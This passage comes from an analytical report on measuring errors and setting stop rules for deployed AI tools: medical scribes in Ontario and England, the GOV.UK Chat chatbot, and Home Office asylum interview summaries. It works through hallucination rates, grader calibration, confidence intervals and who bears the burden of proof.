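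Asgari and colleagues also compare their best results with earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by people, but they count only the major errors in their own results. Including minor ones, experiment 8 had about 3.4 omissions per note, slightly fewer than the four in the earlier research. In their own test of notes written by clinicians, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model and omitted less.

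### From a sentence to a whole note

Clinicians sign whole notes, and these averaged 29 sentences. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one hallucination in a note of that length would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29, or about 35%. The chance of at least one major hallucination, at 0.65% per sentence, would be about 17%.

The errors were clustered, with 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, in the 25 notes of experiment 5. Without that experiment, the same calculation gives about 28% of notes with a hallucination and 13% with a major one. The published rate is thus an average across good and bad designs, whereas a hospital would buy one particular design. The rate also leaves out speech recognition errors, because the experiments began with written transcripts.

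Other studies give very different rates. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for research on medical summaries, a review of 30 studies found hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risk to patients.

### When fewer errors do more harm

Suppose a hospital tests two scribes on 1,000 notes each:

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 200 | 80 |
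| Minor errors | 190 | 40 |
| Major errors | 10 | 40 |
| Score if a major error counts as 10 minor ones | 290 | 440 |

Scribe B makes 60% fewer errors than Scribe A, but four times as many that could change a patient's treatment. The weight of 10 for a major error is a judgement, and the hospital can check whether a different weight would change its choice. The two scribes tie if a major error counts as five minor ones, so anyone who considers a major error worse than that should choose A.

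A poorly chosen score can still hide serious errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 real notes. The physicians rated 356 of their own AI-written drafts. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error carried a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it.

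The physicians rated the severity of each of four types of error from 0 to 5. The quality score started at 4 points and lost 0.2 for each point of severity. A draft with a single error of the highest severity, such as a wrong instruction to continue the current dose of a diabetes drug, therefore scored 3.0. A draft with three mild errors, each of severity 2, scored lower, at 2.8. Only 11 drafts scored below 3, so a hospital with a pass mark of 3 would have passed at least 8 of the 19 drafts with a potentially serious error.

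### How much the clinician's check catches

The physicians at Davis changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unedited. Light editing doesn't prove carelessness, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem. The variation between physicians is more informative, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes over time as a sign of falling vigilance.

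The ratings and edits record only what the physicians noticed, so they can't show how many errors the physicians missed. *For the record*, a 2026 review of note-taking tools in dentistry and wider health care, cites a finding that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. About one in eight of the faulty notes therefore still had such an error after review.

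If the Davis physicians had missed serious errors at that rate, about 50 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered patients' records with one. This estimate is rough because the notes in the older research came from speech recognition, without a language model to summarise the conversation, and a garbled word is easier to spot than a missing symptom or a fluent false sentence.

Clinicians seem to focus their editing on the right sections. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that they edit the assessment and plan most heavily, and Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in the plan. Some clinicians use the AI scribe only for the sections they trust.

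### A stop rule weighted by severity

A hospital's stop rule should therefore count errors in signed notes, since those are the errors that reach patients. Checking the drafts as well would show whether the scribe or the clinicians' review had got worse. For the hospital with 2,000 notes a month, two clinicians could compare 300 random signed notes with their recordings and apply a separate limit to each level of harm:

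| Worst error in the note | Limit in 300 notes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Could kill or permanently injure the patient | 1 | The clinical safety officer pauses the scribe the same day |
| Could otherwise change diagnosis or treatment | 8 | The clinical safety officer pauses the scribe within two working days |
| Minor | None | The supplier receives a monthly list |

Under this rule, one potentially fatal error has the same effect as eight errors of the middle kind, and spelling mistakes alone can never stop the service. If 1% of signed notes contain an error of the middle kind, the monthly check will reach the limit of eight by chance about once in seven years. If the rate rises to 4%, the check will detect the increase about nine times in ten. As with the policy assistant's answers about machinery, one confirmed, potentially fatal error from an incident report should also trigger the pause.

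At ten minutes per note for each clinician, such a check takes 100 hours a month, which uses up some of the time the scribe saves. If the hospital pauses the scribe, doctors go back to typing their own notes, which contain errors too. Before setting its limits, the hospital should therefore apply the same check to notes written without the scribe. It also needs a contract that lets it act on the results. In their July 2026 letter, NHS England and the MHRA told boards to secure the right to monitor and address performance, including when the supplier updates its model.

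### Ontario's approvals and England's pause

Ontario tested AI scribes for accuracy but gave the results little weight when choosing suppliers. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 suppliers that doctors could buy from. Each supplier had submitted notes its scribe produced from the same two simulated recordings. Nine scribes invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important mental health details in at least one note.

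Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 159. Approval required 371 points and there was no minimum score for accuracy, so a supplier could score zero on it and still be approved. Suppliers also produced their notes without evaluators watching, and could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. The province's procurement agency accepted four of the auditor's five recommendations to it and partly accepted the other.

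Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the audit concerned scribes from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Falk is right that the results are a poor guide to current products, and two recordings per supplier were too few to establish an error rate. But the scoring system would have approved an inaccurate scribe in any year, and Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed a note.

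NHS England ordered a pause without measuring an error rate. In June 2025 its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to NHS bodies about suppliers that did not meet its standards. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports that he told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with these suppliers and warned that liability would fall on the local hospital trust, GP practice or individual clinician. Digital Health News' *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025) describes the letter more mildly, as advice to be cautious.

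Missing safety documents are a practical stop criterion because an organisation can check for them in a day, without waiting for a patient to be harmed. This check would miss a supplier whose documents are complete but whose notes are wrong. NHS England has since opened a national registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete. It also asks each adopter to define its own measures of accuracy, so each hospital or GP practice must still decide how many wrong notes are too many.

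## GOV.UK Chat: from 76% to 90% accuracy before public launch

GOV.UK Chat answers the British public's questions about tax, benefits, driving and other government services. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built it with retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot draws only on the site's guidance, and each answer links to the pages it used. GDS tested it with users for more than two years before opening it to everyone with the GOV.UK app.

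### From an invited trial to a public launch

| Stage | Users | Evidence GDS reported | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private trial, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Most survey respondents found the answers useful, but accuracy was too low | Keep improving it |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 people, 23,838 questions | Some people got no answer because of how they phrased the question | Add clarifying questions, then test in the app |
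| App test, October 2025 | 641 people, 2,670 questions | 90% accuracy and an 88% answer rate, published in March 2026 | Release to all app users |
| Soft launch, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 people, 15,000 questions | The "same level of performance" as in the app test | Publicise it |
| Official launch, 14 May 2026 | Open to all app users | None yet | Improve it and explore a website version |

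The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran the 2023 trial in five phases of about two weeks each and evaluated each phase before choosing the next step. Colleagues tried to break the system in the first three phases, a dozen users tried it in the fourth, and GDS opened it to 1,000 invited users in the fifth. Experts then marked a sample of answers. According to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the answers fell short of "the highest level of accuracy demanded for a site like GOV.UK". A few contained hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

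GDS did not publish an accuracy rate with those findings. A minister, Lord Vallance, later told Parliament that the trial's answers were accurate 80% of the time (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). GDS now gives 76% as its earliest benchmark. The two figures may come from different samples or definitions, but neither source explains the gap.

In *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the Government Digital Service (GDS) justified the web pilot by citing a "consistent improvement in accuracy", again without a figure. It limited the pilot to people with questions about running a business. GDS announced the public release in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), after the app test but three months before it published the accuracy results. On 9 March 2026 another minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered a parliamentary question about the chatbot's accuracy by citing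 user testing and "independent evaluation" but gave no number, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A week later, GDS reported the rise from 76% to 90% in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

User satisfaction hardly changed over the same period. In 2023, nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app survey, 73% found them useful and 64% were satisfied, but there were only 45 responses, so the 95% interval around the 73% runs from about 59% to 84%. Satisfaction also rose when GDS simulated faster answers, which didn't make them more accurate. A team that relied on satisfaction could miss a large change in how often its system is wrong.

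### Six criteria and three forms of evaluation

GDS judges each version against six criteria, set out in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026). The last column gives invented examples of failures in answering a parent who asks whether someone earning £99,000 can get tax-free childcare. Eligibility ends when a parent's expected adjusted net income (income after certain deductions) goes above £100,000.

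| Criterion | What GDS looks for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer stays within the GOV.UK content that the search returned | It adds a tip that appears on none of the pages |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains how to open a childcare account |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | It gives the limit as £110,000 |
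| Factual completeness | All necessary details are present | It leaves out the limit |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It includes the limit on one day and omits it on the next |
| Reputational safety | The system avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | It recommends a political party's childcare policy |

Each change to the system had to aim to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. The rule is useful because the criteria can conflict. For example, telling the system to use only sentences that closely match the source may improve groundedness but remove an exception that the parent needs. GDS does not say how large a decline would make it reject a change.

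GDS automates most of its routine testing. It keeps sets of questions with ideal answers, runs the questions through each new version and uses language models to grade the results. Its tool *govuk-chat-evaluation* also tests components separately. For example, it can check whether the system correctly recognises a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer.

Experts also check for problems that the automated tests may miss. Specialists from HMRC, the tax authority, scored answers before the web pilot, and content designers wrote example answers for comparison. Government security experts tried to make the system produce harmful replies. GDS counted 508 such attempts by users during the two pilots and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them, although the count would not include attempts that nobody recognised.

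Live monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems in real conversations for a person to review. It can reveal a new kind of failure quickly, but the flagged answers are a poor basis for estimating the error rate. The monitor selects answers that look suspicious and may miss a fluent answer that omits an exception. To estimate the rate, GDS would need to check a random sample of answers.

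### Checking the automated grader

An automated grader can give a high score for the wrong reason. *Add faithfulness metric*, by a developer on the project (chaecramb, 2025), describes a grader that lists the facts in the source pages, lists the claims in the answer and marks each claim "yes", "no" or "don't know". Only "no" lowers the score, so an invented claim can pass if it is marked "don't know".

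In a trial run with a question about passports, the grader received no source text. It marked the claims "don't know" but gave a perfect score, with the explanation that the answer "fully aligns with the retrieval context". After the team had accepted the code, a colleague traced the fault to a command that developers use for testing. There is no sign that it affected GDS's published figures. A simple precaution is to give the grader answers known to be wrong and check that it fails them.

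To find out how far an automated grader can be trusted, a team needs experts to mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the grader's results. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) describes such a comparison for a chatbot that answers questions about Vietnamese news. People labelled each answer true, false or "not given" (for refusals and irrelevant replies), and the researchers measured how often the automated graders' labels matched.

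Overall agreement can be misleading, though. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are accurate, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and never catches an error. The team should therefore calculate two rates:

- *s*, the share of accurate answers that the grader passes
- *f*, the share of inaccurate answers that the grader passes

If the true accuracy is *a*, the grader's overall pass rate *p* will be

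*p* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

Solving for *a* gives the corrected accuracy:

*a* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose experts mark 300 answers and find 200 accurate and 100 inaccurate. The team has deliberately included many bad answers so that it can estimate *f*. The grader passes 196 of the accurate answers, so *s* is 98%, and 40 of the inaccurate ones, so *f* is 40%. It then passes 900 of 1,000 new answers, which looks like 90% accuracy. The correction gives

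(0.90 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.862, or about 86%.

About 862 of the 1,000 answers are accurate, and the grader passes 845 of them. It also passes 55 of the 138 inaccurate answers, for a total of 900. The actual error rate is nearly 14%, compared with the 10% implied by the grader's results.

This correction is uncertain because the 40% comes from only 100 inaccurate answers. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 31% to 50%, and the corrected accuracy falls from 88% to 83% across that range.

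A grader can also make a good system look worse than it is. If a chatbot is 95% accurate and its grader misjudges 10% of both accurate and inaccurate answers, the pass rate is only 86%. Because most answers are accurate, the grader wrongly fails 9.5% of all answers and wrongly passes only 0.5%.

Even a team that uses its grader only to compare versions should know these rates. With the grader in the worked example, a real improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 5.8 points, because the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by *s* − *f*. The rates may also change when a new model makes different kinds of mistakes. GDS moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's between the web pilot and the app test, which was a good reason to check its graders against experts again. In its accounts of the pilots and the engineering work, GDS does not report how often the graders and experts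 agreed.

### What the 90% covers

GDS arrived at the 90% figure using both expert marking and automated tools. Assessors rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers they rated inaccurate answered only part of the question. Some partial answers are deliberate, because GDS designed the system to give what guidance it can when GOV.UK lacks a complete answer.

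A partial answer can be harmless or mislead someone about money. According to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, *The Times* asked the chatbot about a person whose income would rise from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot replied that the person would still qualify for tax-free childcare, but it didn't mention the £100,000 limit. The conclusion may have been right, because the limit applies only above £100,000, but the person would have been exactly at the limit without knowing it existed.

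The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, found a plainer error in its own test in May 2026. It asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot answered that none would arise, although tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) also describes the chatbot telling someone with a £33,000 pension that they need not repay their winter fuel payment, which would be wrong if other income took their total over £35,000. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader might stop at the confident first sentence.

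LITRG also received a full and correct answer about bank interest. Its results suggested an accuracy below 90% on tax, but it used a small sample and did not publish the number of questions. GDS's figure could still be right, because it is an average over all topics. If a fifth of questions concern tax and the system gets 75% of those right, it must get just under 94% of the rest right to reach 90% overall. Tax was among the most in-demand topics after the soft launch, so a separate accuracy rate for tax would be more useful to taxpayers than the average.

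**The answer rate.** The 90% is also separate from the 88% answer rate, which is the share of in-scope questions that receive an answer. If the 90% applies to answered questions, then of every 100 in-scope questions:

- 79 receive an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792)
- 9 receive an inaccurate or incomplete answer
- 12 receive no answer

Accuracy can rise without more people getting accurate answers. If the system declined 4 of the 9 questions it now gets wrong, accuracy would rise to 94% and the answer rate would fall to 84%, while the same 79 people got accurate answers. That would be an improvement, because four fewer people would be misled. But as with the policy assistant, accuracy alone would not show whether the system was declining too many questions.

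GDS published several sample sizes but did not say which of them, if any, the 90% was based on. In the web pilot, its reviewers scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the app test, they reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, about half of all the questions users asked. If the 90% came from either the 1,084 pairs or the 1,338 questions, the sampling error would be less than two percentage points each way, or somewhat more after allowing for people who asked several questions. The lack of information about what GDS counted is therefore a bigger problem than the size of its samples.

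The rise from 76% is also hard to interpret. Between 2023 and 2025 GDS changed the model, the search, the instructions and the range of topics. The system probably did improve, since GDS worked on known faults and used much stronger models. But without the same questions and marking rules at both dates, we can't tell how much of the 14-point rise came from a better system and how much from a different test.

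GDS also says the chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, without naming them or giving their scores. The Open Data Institute tested general models on more than 22,000 artificial questions about government services, but did not include GOV.UK Chat in the test.

### The transparency record as a list of limitations

British public bodies use algorithmic transparency records to describe the tools they operate. DSIT, GDS's parent department, published one such record, *GOV.UK Chat*, on 7 October 2025. It describes in detail how the system works, and names the senior responsible owner, the exact model version (Claude Sonnet 4) and the evaluation methods. It lists two risks: inaccurate answers and attempts to bypass the safeguards.

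The record is much weaker as an account of known limitations. It gives no accuracy figure, although DSIT says manual evaluations produced performance estimates for internal use. It describes the chatbot as "beating industry standards", but in March 2026 GDS rated the chatbot's accuracy as only "in line with industry benchmarks". The only human review it lists is users checking the linked pages. GDS found in 2023 that some users dismissed the risk of error, and its account of the pilots does not give the share of people who opened the links.

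The record was also out of date, and its page showed no update since publication. On 9 June 2026 it still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which GDS would remove access. By then the chatbot had been open for more than ten weeks to all users of the app, which had 563,000 registered users in the week of the official launch, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). GDS had updated its public guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), on 20 March. The guide warns that the tool can "confidently provide false information", but does not identify which questions are most likely to produce it.

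One known limitation is that the chatbot does not draw on HMRC's manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The Government Digital Service (GDS) learned about the "most common failure modes" from its early trials, according to its archived project summary, *GOV.UK Chat*, which does not list them. A list would help users more than a general warning because they would know when to be especially careful.

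A useful entry in such a list might look like this. The test result and the 5% share are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The answer depends on an income limit, and the user has not given their total income |
| Failure | The chatbot states the general rule and omits the limit |
| Measured rate | 36 of 240 test questions (15%; 95% interval 11% to 20%), each marked by two tax or benefits specialists |
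| Date | Tested in June 2026, with the model, instructions and guidance in use that month |
| People affected | About 16 wrong answers a week, if 5% of questions are of this kind and use stays at the soft-launch level of about 2,100 questions a week |
| Owner | GDS's Director of Products and Services |
| Retest trigger | A new model, changed instructions, a change to any income limit, or three confirmed complaints in a month |

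Users need the condition to know which answers to check, and testers need it to know which questions to write. The rate needs its denominator, because 15% of questions about income limits is very different from 15% of all questions. The date and retest trigger keep the entry from staying in use after the system has changed. If the DSIT record had required an update whenever the number of users passed the stated maximum, the soft launch would soon have triggered one.

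The entry's owner should be able to act on it as well as maintain it. For this failure, GDS could have the chatbot ask for the person's total income before answering. If that did not work, GDS could restrict replies on the subject to a link and a statement of the limit.

### No published threshold for launching or stopping

GDS has not stated a minimum accuracy for launch in its accounts of the trial, the pilots or the release. In 2024 it wrote only that the answers were below the level GOV.UK demanded, so outsiders cannot tell whether 90% met its original standard. GDS may have had an internal threshold. The voluntary cross-government testing framework asks teams to set one at the planning stage, but it appeared after this project had begun.

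The staged release limited the harm that a bad version could cause, and GDS was willing to hold the chatbot back in 2023. A published threshold would have made the later decision to launch easier to judge. Public Sector Network reports that, before the official launch, the minister Ian Murray told *The Times* that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was more accurate than people. GDS's description of its pilot methods doesn't mention testing human advisers on the same questions.

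Those accounts also give no criterion for pausing the chatbot or restricting a topic. GDS runs live monitoring using code in a private repository, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, whose one-line description gives its purpose as identifying "unintended responses". GDS has not published what it does after finding a certain number of them.

Few results have been published since launch. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reported that performance after the soft launch matched the recent pilot, but gave no accuracy rate, answer rate or sample size. If the pilot rates held and all 15,000 questions were in scope, about 1,300 received an inaccurate or incomplete answer. The number would be lower if many questions were out of scope. In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) still called the chatbot experimental and described design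 changes, but gave no new performance figures.

GDS could restrict the chatbot on one topic without switching off the whole service. The system already sorts questions and selects a type of response for each, so GDS could direct users who ask about capital gains tax straight to the guidance while the chatbot continued to answer questions about driving licences. For example, GDS could check 200 randomly chosen tax answers a month and restrict the topic if 30 or more were inaccurate. At a true error rate of 10%, chance would trigger the restriction about once every five years. If the rate rose to 20%, each monthly check would have about a 97% chance of triggering it.

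## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the UK Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two AI tools in deciding asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses a claimant's interview transcript, which can run past 50 pages, for the caseworker deciding the claim. Asylum Policy Search is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. Unlike users of GOV.UK Chat, who can read its answers and open the linked pages, asylum claimants see neither tool's output, and the Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI.

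All asylum decision-makers had the policy search tool by July 2025. The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a parliamentary answer by the minister then responsible. The Home Office has said publicly only that the tools use a large language model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

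Both tools write new text, so they can leave out or distort facts. Suppose a claimant told the interviewer that police detained her twice, the second time after a political rally, and the summary mentions only the first detention. A caseworker who relies on the summary may decide the claim without knowing about the event that best explains her fear of returning. If a later document mentions two detentions, the caseworker may conclude that she changed her story.

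### What the 2024 pilot could detect

The Home Office first compared caseworkers who had the tools with caseworkers who did not. The figures below come from its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
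| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged | 334 with the tool, 95 without | 270 with the tool, 214 without |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes reviewing the transcript | 37 minutes looking for country information |
| Evidence on accuracy | Specialists rejected 9% of summaries | 79% of 39 survey respondents were confident in it |

The 23 minutes saved was a 32% reduction, which implies the comparison group took about 72 minutes per transcript. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office picked offices that were available to take part, so the saving could differ elsewhere.

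The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so this is about six people. About eleven thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Some caseworkers complained that the summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

Technical specialists, who check the quality of casework, read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The Home Office later reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and found that a similar share in each met its quality standard. It concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions.

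That comparison could not reveal any harm from the rejected summaries, because caseworkers never used them. It could only detect other harm, such as harm from faults the specialists missed or from caseworkers skimming the transcript because they had a sound summary. In effect, the pilot tested the summary tool together with specialists who checked every summary. The Home Office then rolled out the tool with specialists checking only a small sample.

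Even if the specialists had left the faulty summaries in, the pilot was probably too small to show the damage. If one faulty summary in five turned a satisfactory decision into an unsatisfactory one, the share of unsatisfactory decisions would rise by 1.8 percentage points (9% × 1/5). *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the chief inspector of borders and immigration (Tuckett, 2026), reports that about half of the decisions sampled in the year to March 2025 were unsatisfactory. With that baseline, a test would need roughly 12,000 decisions in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise.

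The Home Office has published no error rate for the policy search tool. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned from barristers and had published by March 2026, points out that the Home Office seems to have assessed users' confidence instead of the tool's accuracy. But a caseworker who asks about conscientious objectors in a given country and gets a fluent answer with references may feel confident without knowing that the tool left out a relevant paragraph.

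### Spot checks after the rollout

Open Rights Group spent six months gathering information about the live tools through parliamentary questions, ministerial letters and freedom of information requests. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives matching counts of 139 passes and 45 failures. The other 19 summaries apparently received neither result.

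Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review. Specialists had reviewed 56 of these, and 30 failed. Open Rights Group quotes a failure rate of 22% (45 of 203) after the first review and 15% (30 of 203) after the second, and compares both with the pilot's 9%. If all 45 original failures had a second review, at least a third of them passed it, which suggests that the standard leaves a good deal to the reviewer's judgement.

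The 95% confidence interval, the range of true failure rates compatible with the sample, is about 17% to 28% for 45 failures and about 11% to 20% for 30. Both intervals assume that the specialists chose the summaries at random, but neither Illingworth nor the Electronic Immigration Network explains how the summaries were chosen. The true rate could be well below 17% if the specialists started with summaries that caseworkers had complained about, or above 28% if they favoured short transcripts, which are quicker to check. A larger sample chosen in the same way would narrow the interval but would not correct either bias.

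Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries. This is compatible with the 22%, which is the share of checked summaries that failed. The 0.3% is a rough estimate, made by dividing the 203 checked summaries by about 70,000, which is four months of cases at the Home Office's average of 17,515 a month. Nobody outside the department knows how many of those cases had an AI summary, and the tool operated for only a few days of April. With three months of cases, the share would be nearer 0.4%.

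The sample's small share of all summaries matters less than the campaigners imply, because a random sample of 203 gives almost the same confidence interval whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. But if 5% of interviews involved a particular nationality, the sample would contain about ten of them, far too few to show whether the tool does worse for that group.

The pilot and the live checks also seem to have used different marking standards. In the pilot, specialists rejected summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Illingworth reports from a Home Office disclosure that, in live use, a summary fails if the reviewer finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. Reviewers score relevance separately, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on a low relevance score alone.

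A summary with one serious omission could therefore fail in the pilot and pass now, which would make the live figure too low by the pilot's standard. But a reviewer can also now fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful, which would make the figure too high. If the pilot's specialists checked a few hundred summaries, the rise from 9% to 22% is too large to be chance, but the change in marking could still explain part of it. The Home Office could test this by having its specialists mark the same 200 summaries under both standards.

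Voluntary reports would not have revealed the problem. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Specialists who checked 203 summaries found 45 failures.

### Two stop rules and the burden of proof

The Home Office has published no limit on the failure rate of its summaries. According to Norris, it was still setting up arrangements to evaluate the tool the day after launch. A week earlier, in another answer titled *Asylum* (2026), he had responded to a question about error rates with figures only from the pilot.

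Suppose the department had set a limit of 10%, slightly above the rate at which its specialists rejected summaries in the pilot. It would still have had to decide what to do when the evidence was unclear, and a stop criterion can deal with that in two ways:

- Stop once harm is shown. The tool runs until the lower end of the 95% interval is above the limit.
- Continue only while safety is shown. The tool runs only as long as the upper end of the interval is below the limit.

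With 203 summaries checked and a limit of 10%, the two rules give these results:

| Failures in 203 | Stop once harm is shown | Continue only while safety is shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Continue | Continue |
| 12 to 28 | Continue | Stop |
| 29 or more | Stop | Stop |

The Home Office's specialists found 45 failures on first review and 30 on second review, and either count would be enough to stop the tool under both rules. With 45 failures, the choice of rule would matter only if the department raised its limit to between about 17% and 28%. At a limit of 20%, for example, the department could keep the tool running under the first rule because the true rate might be 18%, but would have to stop it under the second because the true rate might be 25%.

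The rules differ in who has to produce the evidence. If the tool runs until someone shows harm, the people who want to stop it have to prove that harm. They are mostly claimants' lawyers, campaigners and members of Parliament, who can't see the summaries and had to obtain the results through formal requests. The Home Office has the summaries, the transcripts and the specialists, and it has to prove the tool is safe if the tool runs only while shown to be so.

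The burden also affects the department's incentive to check summaries. If specialists had checked only 18 summaries and found 4 failures, the failure rate would again be 22%, but the interval would run from 9% to 45%. Under the first rule, the department could then keep using the tool at a limit of 10%, so if it wanted to keep the tool, it would gain by checking fewer summaries. Under the second rule, it would need to check more summaries before it could use the tool.

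The policy search tool is the extreme case because there are no checked answers, so its true error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In April 2026 the Home Office told Parliament that specialists were still testing the tool. A later minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in a letter to an MP that this testing had stopped by August. Without checked answers, the Home Office could not stop the tool under a rule that requires proof of harm, or allow it under a rule that requires proof of safety.

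Requiring proof of safety can keep a sound tool out of use simply because few people have checked its output, and delay harms claimants too. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that 64,426 claims were awaiting an initial decision in figures for 2025, more than half of them for over six months. But the Home Office can keep deciding claims without either tool, and checking about 200 summaries is a small job for a department of its size. There is therefore a strong case for requiring the department to show that the tools are safe. It could have done so before the rollout by having specialists check the first 200 summaries in each region before caseworkers used them.

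### Whether caseworkers catch faulty summaries

The Home Office's main defence is that a person makes every decision. Caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and quality checks cover whether they considered every document. If every caseworker read the whole transcript carefully, a faulty summary would do little harm.

Illingworth argues that this defence contradicts the time savings. The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, so he concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That is a little too strong, because a caseworker who returns to a claim after several weeks may find the right passage faster with a summary and still read everything that matters. But the pilot did not record how much of each transcript people read, so the saving could also have come from skipped pages.

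The Home Office has little evidence on how often caseworkers notice a faulty summary. After the second phase of the pilot, it interviewed 11 users, and none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to mislead, so the interviews couldn't show what caseworkers do with faulty ones.

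Tuckett inspected the quality of asylum decisions between June and December 2025, before the summary tool's full rollout. His findings mostly concern the people now supposed to catch the tool's errors. The Home Office wanted at least 75% of decisions to reach a satisfactory quality score. Inspectors calculated that 54% did in the year to October 2025. In another 40%, the outcome was probably right but the decision had significant or serious errors. In the remaining 6%, the outcome was probably wrong or the decision involved a serious error on a matter such as safeguarding.

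Working conditions make careful reading less likely. In the inspector's survey, 84% of decision-makers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and only 2% said quality. About 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. About 44% had received no mentoring, and decision-makers typically left after about 11 months. A new caseworker who is behind on a target has a strong reason to trust a summary and, with less experience, is less likely to notice what it leaves out.

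Senior caseworkers are meant to check the technical specialists' work, but some offices were not doing these checks. In offices that did, only 38% of assessments on decisions were satisfactory. Staff in the same role screened the pilot's summaries, so the 9% they rejected may not have included every faulty one.

These scores are also a poor way to detect problems with the AI tools. For the same 12 months, the Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory, eight points above the inspectors' figure, and nobody could reconcile the two. With a discrepancy that large, a two-point fall caused by bad summaries would go unnoticed. The department also planned to relabel many unsatisfactory decisions in its public statistics as "correct decisions with errors", which could hide a rise in such errors. A reviewer who finds that a decision ignored a second detention also has no particular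 reason to check whether the summary had left it out.

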